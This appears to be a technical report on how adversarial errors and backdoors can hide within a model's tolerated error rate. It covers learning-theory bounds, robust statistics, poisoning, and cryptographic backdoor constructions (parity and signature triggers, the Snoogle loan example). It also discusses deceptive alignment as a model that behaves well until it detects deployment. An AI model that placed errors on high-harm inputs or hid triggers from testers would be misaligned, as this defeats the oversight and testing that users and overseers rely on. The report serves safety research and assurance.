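# How much adversarial behavior can hide inside a model's tolerated error budget

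## What a tolerated error rate promises and what it leaves open

An error budget is the largest share of inputs a machine-learning model may get wrong and still count as acceptable. Nearly every model in use has one, written down or not, because engineers can seldom make a model right on every input and users seldom need that. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, gives one misclassification in 10,000 as a rate that may well satisfy a tester. It argues that testers can find counterexamples to any model, so one failed test proves little and only statistics over many tests can show whether the model is good enough. This reasoning is sensible when errors are accidental. It is much less clear how useful the statistics are when someone chooses which inputs the model gets wrong, since the model could then meet its accuracy target and still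 fail on exactly the inputs where a wrong answer does the most damage.

Putting the question exactly takes a little notation. The target, f, is the function the model should match, such as the correct diagnosis for every X-ray image. The input distribution, D, gives each input the probability that it turns up in use. The error rate of a model g is the probability that g and f disagree on a random input x from D:

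err(g) = Pr[ g(x) ≠ f(x) ]

The error budget, ε, is the highest error rate that whoever accepts the model will tolerate. The error rate weights each input by its probability under D, so a model can be wrong on billions of different inputs and stay within a budget of 1/10,000 if those inputs almost never come up. Another model can exceed the same budget with one mistake on a very common input. Accuracy-based assurance means trusting a model because its measured error on sampled inputs is below ε.

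### The PAC guarantee

Learning theory has a standard promise about ε, which goes by the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC. It began when Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, set out what it would mean for a machine to learn a concept from examples. The learner receives random examples from a distribution that nature may fix in any way at all. It runs for a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem and returns a model g such that

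Pr[ err(g) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

"Approximately correct" refers to ε, the tolerated error rate. "Probably" refers to δ, the chance that learning fails because the random examples were too unrepresentative. Valiant used a single parameter for both and remarked that two would be more precise. The number of examples a learner needs grows with 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the VC dimension of the class of models, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

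Valiant's urn example shows what the guarantee leaves out. The urn holds a vast number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions, and the goal is to draw a sample whose types account for at least 99% of the marbles. Valiant proved that 200 × (S + ln 100) draws are enough for 99% confidence, or about 2,900 draws for ten types. The types missing from the sample tend to be the rarest ones, so the marbles it fails to represent are not a random selection from the urn.

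The guarantee must hold for every distribution, but it does not restrict which inputs the model gets wrong. It also applies only when someone has run the learning procedure honestly. A buyer who receives only the finished model cannot rely on the guarantee and has to test the model.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from D and the model gets every one right. If its true error rate were ε, the chance of this would be (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about e^(−εn), which drops to 5% when εn = ln 20 ≈ 3. After n tests without an error, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, which they credit to Hanley, to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 operations without a complication. More generally,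 hitting a set of inputs of weight ε with probability at least 1 − η takes ln(1/η)/ε random queries (Srivastava, 2026, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*). At ε = 1/10,000, moving from 95% to 99% confidence increases the number of tests needed from about 30,000 to about 46,000.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. The exact requirement is 299 clean trials for a failure rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit had 2,100 items. A model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 would pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a much-cited set of harmful prompts, 94.9% of the time.

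These counts assume independent tests, but test authors often write many variants of one template. Kaur's rough correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 30,000 tests carry about as much information as 8,800 independent ones.

The probability that all n tests come back clean is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which depends on the errors only through their total weight, ε. A clean run is therefore just as likely whether the errors are scattered over the whole input space or concentrated in one small part of it. Even with a perfect sample, a tester who sees thirty thousand clean tests can conclude only that errors are rare, not which inputs cause them or what the model does on those inputs.

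The bound also does not carry over to a different distribution. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. Srivastava proved that if the expected number of rare-condition inputs in the tests is at most 1/6, any estimate of the risk in use has a worst-case expected error of at least 5/24 of the condition's share in use multiplied by the gap in average loss between rare-condition and ordinary inputs. For a car that drives only in snow, with a loss gap of 1, this minimum is about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

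### Backdoors, triggers and testers

A backdoor is a mechanism deliberately hidden in a model that makes it behave as the planter wishes on certain inputs and normally on others. A trigger is an input, or a change to an input, that activates the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) splits the planter's work into two algorithms. The first trains the model and returns it with a secret backdoor key. The second takes the key and any input, and produces a nearby input on which the model's answer flips.

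What a tester can find depends on their access to the model and their computing power. A tester with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while one with white-box access has a full description of the model, including its weights. In both cases, cryptographers ask what an efficient tester can do, meaning one whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. This restriction matters because a tester with unlimited computation could check a model with 300-bit inputs by querying all 2³⁰⁰ of them and comparing each answer with the target, which no physical machine will ever do.

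Random sampling is almost by definition a poor way to find a well-hidden backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if honest training yields accurate models, a backdoored model can pass for an honest one only if the backdoored inputs make up a vanishingly small share of the data distribution D. Such a backdoor therefore fits inside any realistic error budget. For some backdoors, they also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can detect them.

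### Random errors and placed errors

How much is it worth to an adversary to choose where the errors go? Let h(x) be the harm that an error on input x causes. Suppose first that errors have nothing to do with harm, so that a dangerous input is as likely as a harmless one to be among them. The expected harm per query is then ε·E[h], where E[h] is the average of h over D. An adversary does better by ranking the inputs by harm and working down from the top until the budget runs out. The expected harm per query becomes

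ε × (average of h over the worst ε share of inputs)

In finance, the average in brackets is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) credits the definition to Rockafellar and Uryasev and writes it, in this notation, as the smallest value over all w of w + E[max(h − w, 0)]/ε. When ε is 1, CVaR is the average over all cases, and as ε shrinks, it rises towards the worst case. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) uses CVaR to train models for something between average and worst-case performance.

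Suppose the error budget is 1%, and an error does 10,000 units of harm on 0.1% of inputs and 1 unit on the rest. The average harm of an error across all inputs is then E[h] = 0.001 × 10,000 + 0.999 × 1 = 10.999. If errors are unrelated to harm, the expected harm per query is 0.01 × 10.999, or about 0.11. An adversary can instead err on every dangerous input, which uses a tenth of the budget and does 10 units of expected harm per query. Its remaining errors, on 0.9% of inputs, add only 0.009. The total is about 10.0, or 91 times the harm from errors unrelated to harm.

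The factor is at most 1/ε, which here is 100. The worst 1% of inputs can account for at most the total harm, E[h], and E[h] divided by ε·E[h] is 1/ε. The example stays below 100 because 9% of the total harm comes from ordinary inputs that the budget does not cover.

With the same harms, a tighter budget gives these figures:

| Error budget ε | Clean tests needed (95%) | Harm per query, unrelated errors | Harm per query, placed errors | Factor | Ceiling 1/ε |
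|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.11 | 10.0 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.011 | 10.0 | 909 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.0011 | 1.0 | 909 | 10,000 |

Tightening the error budget from 1% to 0.1% cuts the harm from accidental errors tenfold but barely reduces the harm from an adversary, who needed only a tenth of the 1% budget. The budget constrains the adversary only when it is too small to cover all the dangerous inputs. Limiting an adversary to 0.11 harm per query, the level accidental errors cause at 1%, would require a budget of about 1.1 in 100,000. Verifying that budget with an error-free test takes roughly 272,000 samples, compared with 299 for the 1% budget.

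Both sides of the comparison are idealized. Honest errors may well be related to harm, because models often do worse on unusual inputs, and in medicine or driving those can be the dangerous ones. That would shrink the factor. For the most extreme harms, the factor should probably be larger. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, argues in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to take by chance, whereas a deceptive system would sometimes take them on purpose.

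The analysis overstates the adversary's power by assuming someone who knows h on every input and can use it to choose exactly where the model is wrong. But it understates that power by assuming that inputs keep coming from D, when an attacker can choose which inputs to send. A trigger with a probability of one in a trillion under D uses almost none of the error budget, yet it works every time an attacker who knows it sends it.

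### Three adversaries

This report has not yet specified who the adversary is, and that matters. One possibility is a dishonest trainer who hands over a finished model. In the setting of Goldwasser and colleagues, a client hires a company to train a model. The company controls the code and the random numbers, and may keep a backdoor key to use or sell later.

A data poisoner corrupts some of the training examples but doesn't directly change the weights, since an honest party trains the model. The poisoner's budget is the share of the training data it can corrupt, which is the quantity described by Huber's 1964 contamination model. This share need not equal ε. Corrupting 0.1% of the examples might produce errors on far more or far less than 0.1% of the inputs.

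The third possibility is the model itself. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor, in which a model reasons about its training objective and performs well until it finds clues that training is over. Ordinary training produces this backdoor without anyone planting it or holding a key, so ARC treats the training process as the attacker. ARC acknowledges that the analogy is limited, because an attacker without constraints always wins and any particular constraint may be unrealistic. It also considers it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as a cryptographic construction, though it finds a looser kind of obfuscation plausible. A proof that a trainer can hide a backdoor is therefore weak evidence that a model will develop one unprompted. The defender has the advantage of being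 able to watch the whole training run. Testing the finished model may not help much. A deceptive model would presumably sometimes mistake a test for deployment, but ARC warns that billions of samples might not include one such mistake.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had this third adversary in mind when it stated the problem in 2025. It hopes to obtain guarantees for advanced systems, for instance from training by debate, that cover all but a share ε of cases. Standard learning theory treats the failures as random draws from the data distribution, but in the worst case for safety, the model is capable enough to control them. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, lists two open problems. One is whether developers can restrict what a system can do in the remaining ε cases. The other is whether theory can tie an adversary's influence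 to the severity of the resulting failure, from a typo in a discharge note to a hundredfold overdose.

For inputs drawn from D, the CVaR formula answers the second question in the extreme case where an adversary fully controls which inputs go wrong. Real trainers, poisoners and models have less control. They also have to get past whoever inspects the model, and how hard that is depends greatly on whether the inspector has unlimited computation or can run only efficient tests.

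## Huber contamination and malicious noise, from 1964

Statisticians worked out how much damage a small share of bad data can do two decades before Valiant defined PAC learning. In 1964 the Swiss statistician Peter Huber studied observations that mostly follow a familiar distribution P, typically a normal distribution with an unknown center, while a small share ε follow some other distribution Q. The data as a whole then follow

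(1 − ε)P + εQ

Each observation comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε, and the analyst never learns which distribution produced it. Here ε is the expected fraction of bad data, not a model's error rate.

Q can be any distribution. Huber started from the observation that real data are only approximately normal, and that seemingly mild departures from normality can ruin the sample mean. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) lists some usual causes, such as failing equipment, mistyped entries and a subpopulation that a medical study overlooked. Such errors are too erratic to model, so it makes sense to look for methods that work for any Q. These methods also withstand an adversary who chooses Q, although Huber had gross errors in mind, not sabotage. *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Hampel,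 1992) calls Huber's paper the founding paper of its field because it gave the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to hold approximately.

Jaeckel noted in *Robust Estimates of Location* (1971) that theorists usually assumed a symmetric distribution and estimated its center of symmetry. This assumption made the analyst's problem easier than it would be against an adversary, who has no reason to preserve the symmetry and does more damage by putting all the bad data on one side.

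### How far the mean and the median move

Let P be the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the adversary put all of Q at a single value M. The mean of the data is then εM, so the adversary can move it any distance by making M large enough. With ε = 10%, setting M to 10,000 moves the mean to 1,000.

The median behaves quite differently. To push it up as far as possible, the adversary places every bad observation above it. The new median m is then the point below which the honest observations alone make up half of all the data:

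(1 − ε)Φ(m) = 1/2, so m = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

Here Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below m, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. At ε = 10%, Φ(m) is 0.556, so the largest shift, m, is about 0.14. The largest shift is about 0.013 at ε = 1% and 0.57 at 30%. Bad values of 10 and 10 billion have the same effect, because the median depends only on how many observations lie on each side. At 50% there is no bound, because the adversary supplies as much data as the honest source.

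Huber's own estimator lies between the mean and the median. It minimizes a penalty that grows with the square of an observation's distance from the estimate up to a threshold and linearly beyond it, which bounds the influence of any single observation. The estimator approaches the mean as the threshold rises and the median as the threshold falls toward zero.

### A limit for every estimator

No method can do better than the median's 0.14. The short proof uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.

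Suppose that two honest distributions, P₁ and P₂, are at total variation distance t = ε/(1 − ε), with ε below 1/2. They then have a common part C and differ in the rest:

P₁ = (1 − t)C + tR₁

P₂ = (1 − t)C + tR₂

If P₁ is the truth, the adversary contaminates it with R₂. If P₂ is the truth, the adversary uses R₁. Since (1 − ε)t = ε and (1 − ε)(1 − t) = 1 − 2ε, the data in both cases follow

(1 − 2ε)C + εR₁ + εR₂

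The two situations produce exactly the same data. No estimator can separate them, however many observations it has and however long it computes.

For normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means −a and a, the total variation distance is 2Φ(a) − 1. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives Φ(a) = 1/(2(1 − ε)), which is the equation for the median's largest shift. At ε = 10%, an adversary can make distributions with means 0.28 apart look identical, so any estimator is off by at least 0.14 in one of the two cases. The median is never off by more than that, apart from ordinary sampling error, so no estimator has a smaller worst-case error. For small ε, Diakonikolas and colleagues give the limit as √(π/2)·ε, or about 1.25ε.

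*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) extends the argument to any quantity an analyst might estimate. The unavoidable error depends on how much that quantity can differ between two distributions about ε/(1 − ε) apart. For the mean of a p-dimensional normal distribution estimated from n observations, the squared error is at least on the order of the larger of p/n and ε². Collecting more data reduces p/n but not ε².

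Huber's adversary can only add data, so every honest value keeps at least a 1 − ε share of its original probability. Under total-variation contamination, the adversary can also remove an ε share of the honest distribution and replace it with something else. It can now make two distributions up to 2ε apart indistinguishable, because the half-and-half mixture of them is within ε of each. For normals at ε = 10%, the condition becomes 2Φ(a) − 1 = 0.2, which gives a = 0.25. The adversary can therefore make normals with means 0.51 apart look identical, and can move the median by 0.25 instead of 0.14. As ε shrinks, the ratio between these two maximum shifts approaches two.

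### Malicious examples

Valiant added errors to the PAC model in 1985, a year after defining it. Each training example is genuine with a fixed probability, and otherwise an adversary chooses it freely. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the target, the input distribution and the current state of the learning algorithm. This is close to Huber's model, except that the adversary can adapt to the sample as it is drawn. Let η be the share of malicious examples, since ε is used for the error budget.

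Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε). Their argument needs only two possible target concepts, c₁ and c₂, and four inputs. Both concepts make v positive and x negative. They disagree about u, which is positive only under c₁, and about w, which is positive only under c₂. The learner may ask for positive or negative examples. Under c₁, honest positive examples are u with probability ε and v otherwise, and the adversary inserts w. Under c₂, honest positive examples are w with probability ε and v otherwise, and the adversary inserts u. When the learner asks for a positive example, it therefore sees:

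| Input | Probability if c₁ is true | Probability if c₂ is true |
|---|---|---|
| u | (1 − η)ε | η |
| v | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | (1 − η)(1 − ε) |
| w | η | (1 − η)ε |

The columns match when η = (1 − η)ε, which rearranges to η = ε/(1 + ε). The adversary does the same to the negative examples with u and w swapped. Any fixed label the learner gives to u is wrong under one of the concepts and produces an error of ε. For 90% accuracy, the malicious share must stay below 1/11, or about 9.1%.

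Solving the condition for ε gives ε = η/(1 − η), which is Huber's threshold again. Kearns and Li had in effect applied the argument about two normal distributions to classifiers. They also showed that the limit is correct to within a constant factor, because whenever η is below ε/4, a rule that comes close to minimizing disagreements with a large enough sample has error below ε.

Learners tolerate random errors far better than malicious ones. If each label is flipped with a fixed probability below one half, learners can reach any accuracy given enough data. Angluin and Laird showed that they can do so efficiently for some useful classes of logical formula. A learner can therefore reach 90% accuracy with 40% random label errors, but may fail to reach it with 10% malicious errors.

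Finding the best-fitting rule can take a very long search, so efficient learners might have to tolerate less noise than the optimum. Kearns and Li gave evidence of this in 1993 for conjunctions, rules of the form "A and B and not C". They showed that an efficient learner that outputs conjunctions and tolerates nearly the optimal amount of noise would also yield a better approximation algorithm for set cover, a classic hard problem in combinatorial optimization.

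### Nasty noise

Malicious noise affects randomly selected examples, so the adversary cannot choose which honest examples to replace. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz removed that restriction in *PAC learning with nasty noise* (2002). Their adversary sees the complete training set, picks about a fraction η of the examples and replaces them with others of its choice.

The best guarantee for a fixed rule now worsens from η/(1 − η) to about 2η. Suppose two possible targets differ only on a single common input, x*, which makes up 2η of the distribution. The adversary changes the label on half of its appearances, which uses its full budget of η. Under either target, the learner then sees x* labeled positive half the time and negative half the time. Any fixed answer is wrong for one of the targets, with an error of 2η. As with the median, the error doubles because this adversary can remove examples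 as well as add them.

Given enough data, an ideal learner that finds the best-fitting rule in a class of limited VC dimension keeps its error to about twice the share of its training data that is poisoned. Ordinary neural-network training has no such guarantee.

Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, found that learners can achieve lower error if their rules can use randomness. The table gives the lowest error each kind of rule can guarantee, omitting a small excess that shrinks with more data.

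| What the adversary may do | Best fixed rule | Best randomized rule |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | half of η/(1 − η) |
| Nasty noise, unknown input distribution | 2η | 1.5η |
| Nasty noise, known input distribution | 2η | η |
| Changes to labels only | 2η | η |

At x* the randomized rule answers by coin toss, so it is wrong half the time, whereas a fixed rule may always be wrong there. This lowers the expected error, but a patient whose scan is x* still has a 50% chance of a wrong answer. Blanc also showed that a fixed rule can do about as well as a randomized one if no single input is very common, so common inputs such as x* are the only obstacle. Blanc adds that in practice there is little reason not to memorize the labels of such inputs.

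All these bounds concern average error. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) studied an adversary who knows which input the model will face and corrupts an η share of the training data to make it fail on that input. Hanneke and colleagues had proved in 2022 that when some rule in the class fits the honest data perfectly, the best achievable error is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that when no rule fits perfectly, the best achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

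A simplified version of their setting, with the training data split equally among d unrelated groups of inputs, shows where the factor d comes from. An adversary that needs the model to fail in only one group can use its whole budget there, corrupting a dη share of that group's examples. With d = 100 and η = 0.1%, the adversary controls 10% of the data that matter for the chosen input, although average error might stay near 0.2%. Both figures can hold because the targeted adversary poisons the data afresh for each chosen input, so a low average error does not protect an input the attacker picked in advance.

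Deterministic learners do much worse when no rule fits perfectly. An adversary can push their error on the chosen input close to 100% by changing about 1/√n of the n examples, or roughly a thousand out of a million. Picking the rule at random, with better-fitting rules more likely, brings the error back down to √(dη). A suitable version of this learner keeps its guarantee even if the adversary sees the random bits in advance.

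### What efficient algorithms can do

For a single number, the median is optimal and quick to compute. Most modern data have many dimensions, where taking the median of each coordinate separately fails. With ε = 10%, an adversary who places all the bad points far out along the diagonal moves every coordinate by 0.14 standard deviations, which shifts the estimate by a total of 0.14√d in d dimensions. At 10,000 dimensions, that is 14 standard deviations. Statisticians had a better estimator, the Tukey median, which accounts for every direction and not just the coordinate axes, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently in general.

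In 2016, Diakonikolas and colleagues, and concurrently Lai, Rao and Vempala, introduced efficient methods with much better guarantees. The algorithm from Diakonikolas and colleagues looks for directions in which the data vary more than they should. Suppose an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the data wants to move the mean by δ in some direction. The bad points must lie δ/ε away from the honest mean on average, which adds at least (1 − ε)δ²/ε to the variance. Moving the mean by one standard deviation with 10% of the data raises the variance in that direction from 1 to at least 9.9. The algorithm finds the direction, removes the extreme points and repeats until the variance looks normal. Defenders later applied the same spectral idea to poisoned training data.

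An adversary can still have a small undetected effect by keeping its points among the ordinary extremes of the honest data. This limits methods that check one direction at a time to an error of order ε√log(1/ε). In 2017 Diakonikolas and colleagues gave a polynomial-time method that examines many directions together. When the adversary can only add data, the method's error in estimating the mean is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

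If the adversary can also remove data, efficient algorithms seem unable to match the error of order ε that is possible with unlimited computation. An earlier proof by three of the same researchers covers algorithms that use the data only through averages, as most known methods do. Such an algorithm needs more than polynomially many averages to get its error below order ε√log(1/ε). With natural logarithms, the extra factor is about 1.5 at ε = 10% and 3 at ε = 0.01%, so the increase in error is modest here.

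The difference between malicious and nasty noise is enormous in some learning problems. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two for efficient learners. With unlimited time, the difference hardly matters, because searching the whole class for the best-fitting rule gives an error proportional to the noise rate η in both cases. It also hardly matters for efficient learners that must work for every input distribution, because they can already handle the change in distribution that nasty noise causes by removing examples.

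For learners that specialize in one known distribution, the gap between the malicious noise and the nasty noise they can tolerate can be arbitrarily large. Blanc and colleagues showed this assuming that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under that assumption, for any ratio r, say 1,000, there is a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately with a malicious share η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn even to 51% accuracy with a nasty share of η/r.

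Each rule in their construction contains a secret key. The labels of some inputs encode the key in bits that are nearly all 0, and the remaining labels look random to anyone without the key. A malicious adversary can contradict a bit by adding examples with the opposite label, but the learner then sees both labels and knows that bit is unreliable. The code is designed to work even with many bits missing. A nasty adversary can instead replace the few encoding examples labeled 1 with examples labeled 0. The encoding is then all zeros whatever the key was, and the learner sees no contradiction. A learner with unlimited time could still test every possible key against the remaining labels, but an efficient learner cannot.

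Blanc and colleagues acknowledge that this class is artificial. They also found that the gap nearly closes for a large family of learners, those that discard contradictory pairs, where the same input appears with both labels. If such a learner tolerates malicious noise at rate η, it also tolerates nasty noise at a rate just under η/2.

### Whether it helps to hide the data

Nasty noise differs from total-variation contamination in that its adversary is adaptive, meaning it sees the sample before corrupting it. The total-variation adversary is oblivious, meaning it fixes a corrupted distribution before the sample is drawn from it. The adaptive adversary would seem to be much stronger, since it can exploit chance patterns in the sample.

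In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2025) proved that an adversary gains only a limited advantage from seeing the sample before corrupting it. (This is Gregory Valiant, not the Leslie Valiant of PAC learning.) Their remedy is to collect a much larger sample and run the original algorithm on a random part of it. The adversary has to corrupt the large sample without knowing which points the algorithm will use, which removes nearly all the benefit of having seen them. The result holds for adversaries who add, remove or replace data or change labels, and the method preserves the algorithm's efficiency. Blanc and Valiant interpret this to mean that keeping a dataset private does not add much robustness.

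In their bound, however, the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original, so an algorithm that needs 1,000 examples would need something like a trillion. Some increase is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant cite *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), which studies how to decide whether a normal distribution has mean zero. For suitable parameters, n samples are enough against an oblivious adversary who adds data, but an adaptive one raises the requirement to about n^(4/3), or 10,000 samples instead of 1,000. The gap between the fourth power and the power 4/3 leaves plenty of room to improve the bound.

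### From contaminated data to a contaminated model

Huber's formula can describe a model's behavior as well as its training data. Suppose that on every run, whatever the input, a model behaves properly with probability 1 − ε and otherwise does something an adversary chose. The model is then Huber-contaminated, meaning that its outputs on any given input follow (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the honest output distribution for that input and Q is the adversary's.

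A user can cure this by running the model several times and taking the majority answer, provided that the question has one right answer and the runs fail independently. With an error rate of 10%, a vote of three is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. For eleven runs to go wrong, at least six must fail:

Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0003

With 21 runs, the figure drops to about 1.4 in a million. The adversary's choice of Q makes no difference, for much the same reason that distant outliers cannot move the median far.

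If a deterministic model gives wrong answers on a fixed set of inputs with total weight ε, voting over eleven runs doesn't reduce its error, because every run on one of those inputs returns the same wrong answer.

This model is total-variation contaminated. The distribution of its input-answer pairs (x, g(x)) differs from that of the correct pairs (x, f(x)) only where f and g disagree, and the total variation distance between the two is exactly err(g) = ε. On each input in the bad set, a wrong pair replaces the correct one. Huber contamination at level ε would leave each correct pair with at least 1 − ε of its original probability. Since the model never gives the correct answer on these inputs, Huber contamination cannot describe it with any contamination share below 100%.

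An ordinary accuracy test runs each sampled input once, so it measures only the total error rate and cannot distinguish the two models. Running each input twice distinguishes them. With yes-or-no answers and a 10% error rate, the randomly failing model gives two different answers on 18% of repeated inputs, while the deterministic model always gives the same answer. Consistency is therefore no evidence of correctness, and an adversary who expects users to take a majority vote over repeated runs would prefer to be consistent.

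Real models may fall between these extremes, with an error probability r(x) that depends on the input and averages ε. A majority vote over many reruns corrects the inputs where r(x) is below one half and makes the errors permanent where it is above, so voting can raise the overall error rate. For example, a model that is wrong 51% of the time on 1.96% of inputs, and always right on the rest, has an error rate of 1%, which approaches 1.96% as the number of votes grows. The worst case is just under 2ε, because at most a 2ε share of inputs can have an error probability of one half or more. Voting also doesn't help on disputed inputs where a randomized rule tosses a fair coin, as in Blanc's construction.

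Random sampling does not guarantee that a language model's failures are independent across reruns. If a certain phrase in the prompt triggers misbehavior, rerunning the prompt triggers it again. Failures may also persist within a conversation, which is why some researchers treat a language model as a mixture over whole conversations rather than single replies. Asking several models helps only to the extent that they fail on different inputs, and models trained on the same poisoned data may well fail on the same ones.

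Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker who targets one input can also corrupt the model's answers on all its close neighbors without noticeably lowering average accuracy, so varying the input slightly does not avoid deliberately placed errors. For target functions with enough mathematical structure, they can instead compute the answer from the model's outputs at random, distant inputs. This form of self-correction makes fixed errors behave like random ones.

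### Which guarantees survive the move

The guarantees about aggregates carry over to models. Suppose a health agency runs a model on a whole population whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, and reports the median output. A model that is wrong on 10% of people can move that median by at most about 0.25, regardless of which people it gets wrong and what values it outputs for them. It can move the mean by any amount unless its outputs are bounded. Neither statistic helps a person whose own result is wrong.

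The learning guarantees, like the PAC guarantee, assume honest training. They limit a data poisoner but not a dishonest trainer, who can use the entire error budget. Filters that detect excess variance have the same limitation. They also depend on knowing roughly how honest data are distributed, and there is no known distribution to compare a finished model's errors against.

The impossibility argument applies in full here. Suppose two possible targets, f₀ and f₁, disagree on a 2ε share of inputs. A model can match f₀ on half of the disputed inputs, by probability, f₁ on the other half, and both targets everywhere else. Its error rate is then exactly ε whichever target is correct. Even with all the weights, unlimited computing power and a guarantee that the error rate is at most ε, a buyer cannot work out which half of the disputed answers is wrong. The buyer needs correct answers from outside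 the model, either for the disputed inputs or for others that reveal which target is correct.

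## Backdoors that no efficient test can find, 2022

Goldwasser and colleagues open their paper with the example of a bank that hires a company, which they call Snoogle, to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. Each application gives a name, an age, an income, an address and a requested amount. The bank tests the finished classifier on applications it has held back and finds it as accurate as promised. But Snoogle has built in a backdoor and now sells a "profile-cleaning" service. For a fee, it tells customers which minor details to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the bank approves the loan.

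The held-out test misses the backdoor because cleaned applications almost never appear among ordinary ones. The bank could also probe the model with odd inputs or pay an expert to study its weights, but for some models the paper's proofs of undetectability cover those tests too. Other researchers had been planting and searching for backdoors for several years, but they usually used "undetectable" to mean only that the defenses available at the time had failed.

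### What "undetectable" means

The formal definition names the planter's two algorithms Backdoor and Activate, and compares Backdoor with an honest training algorithm, Train. Train takes samples from D and returns a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. Backdoor returns a classifier h̃ and a key, bk, which Activate uses to turn an input x into an input x′ such that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

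The double bars denote the distance between two inputs, and γ is the largest change the attacker may make. If the model outputs a number between −1 and 1, the attacker can also choose which end of that range the output is pushed to.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can tell h̃ from h. Suppose a tester A receives one of the two models and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The requirement is that

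| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1] | is negligible in n

The security parameter n sets the length of the keys, and the tester may run for any time polynomial in n. "Negligible" means that as n grows, the difference eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n² and the reciprocal of every other polynomial. The definition covers every efficient test, including ones nobody has invented yet.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it by querying the model, and white-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it even with access to all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker grade of undetectability, for testers who see only averages such as the model's measured loss. Accuracy-based assurance gives a buyer only such averages.

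Undetectability is relative to Train, so it does not make h̃ a good model if Train produces bad ones.

### A trigger made of parities

The simplest construction in the paper needs no cryptography. The trainer divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret string v of n random bits. Each group has a parity, 0 or 1, depending on whether an even or odd number of its coordinates are non-negative. An extra circuit runs alongside the original network and compares the n parities with v. If they all match, the model outputs the sign of one designated coordinate. Otherwise, it outputs the original network's answer.

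For any input chosen without knowledge of v, the chance that all the parities match is 2⁻ⁿ. A tester who makes q queries therefore finds a trigger with probability at most q/2ⁿ, no matter how much they compute between queries. With n = 128 and a trillion queries, that bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Someone who knows v can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group, and one more flip sets the answer.

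However, v is stored in the network, so anyone who looks inside and finds it can make triggers too. Someone could also work out v by collecting enough cleaned applications, so Snoogle would soon have competitors.

### A trigger made of signatures

Digital signatures solve the problem of competitors. A signature scheme has three algorithms. The first generates a secret signing key, sk, and a public verification key, vk. The second uses sk to compute a signature σ for a message. The third, Verify, uses vk to check whether σ is valid for that message. The scheme is secure if any efficient forger who has vk and can request signatures on many messages of its choice has only a negligible probability of producing a new valid message-signature pair. The paper uses a strong version of this definition, which counts even a second signature on an already signed message as a forgery. Naor and Yung in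 1989 and Rompel in 1990 showed how to build signature schemes from one-way functions.

Snoogle can attach a verifier to any classifier h. It treats each input as having three parts: w, which is most of the input; a single bit, y; and a string σ as long as a signature. The backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts
h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To get a loan approved, Snoogle sets y to 0, uses its secret key to sign w and y together, and writes the signature into the σ part of the application. The verifier accepts the signature, and the model outputs +1. The original and cleaned applications differ in at most n + 1 bits, where n is the length of the signature. Snoogle can do this without training data and without retraining h.

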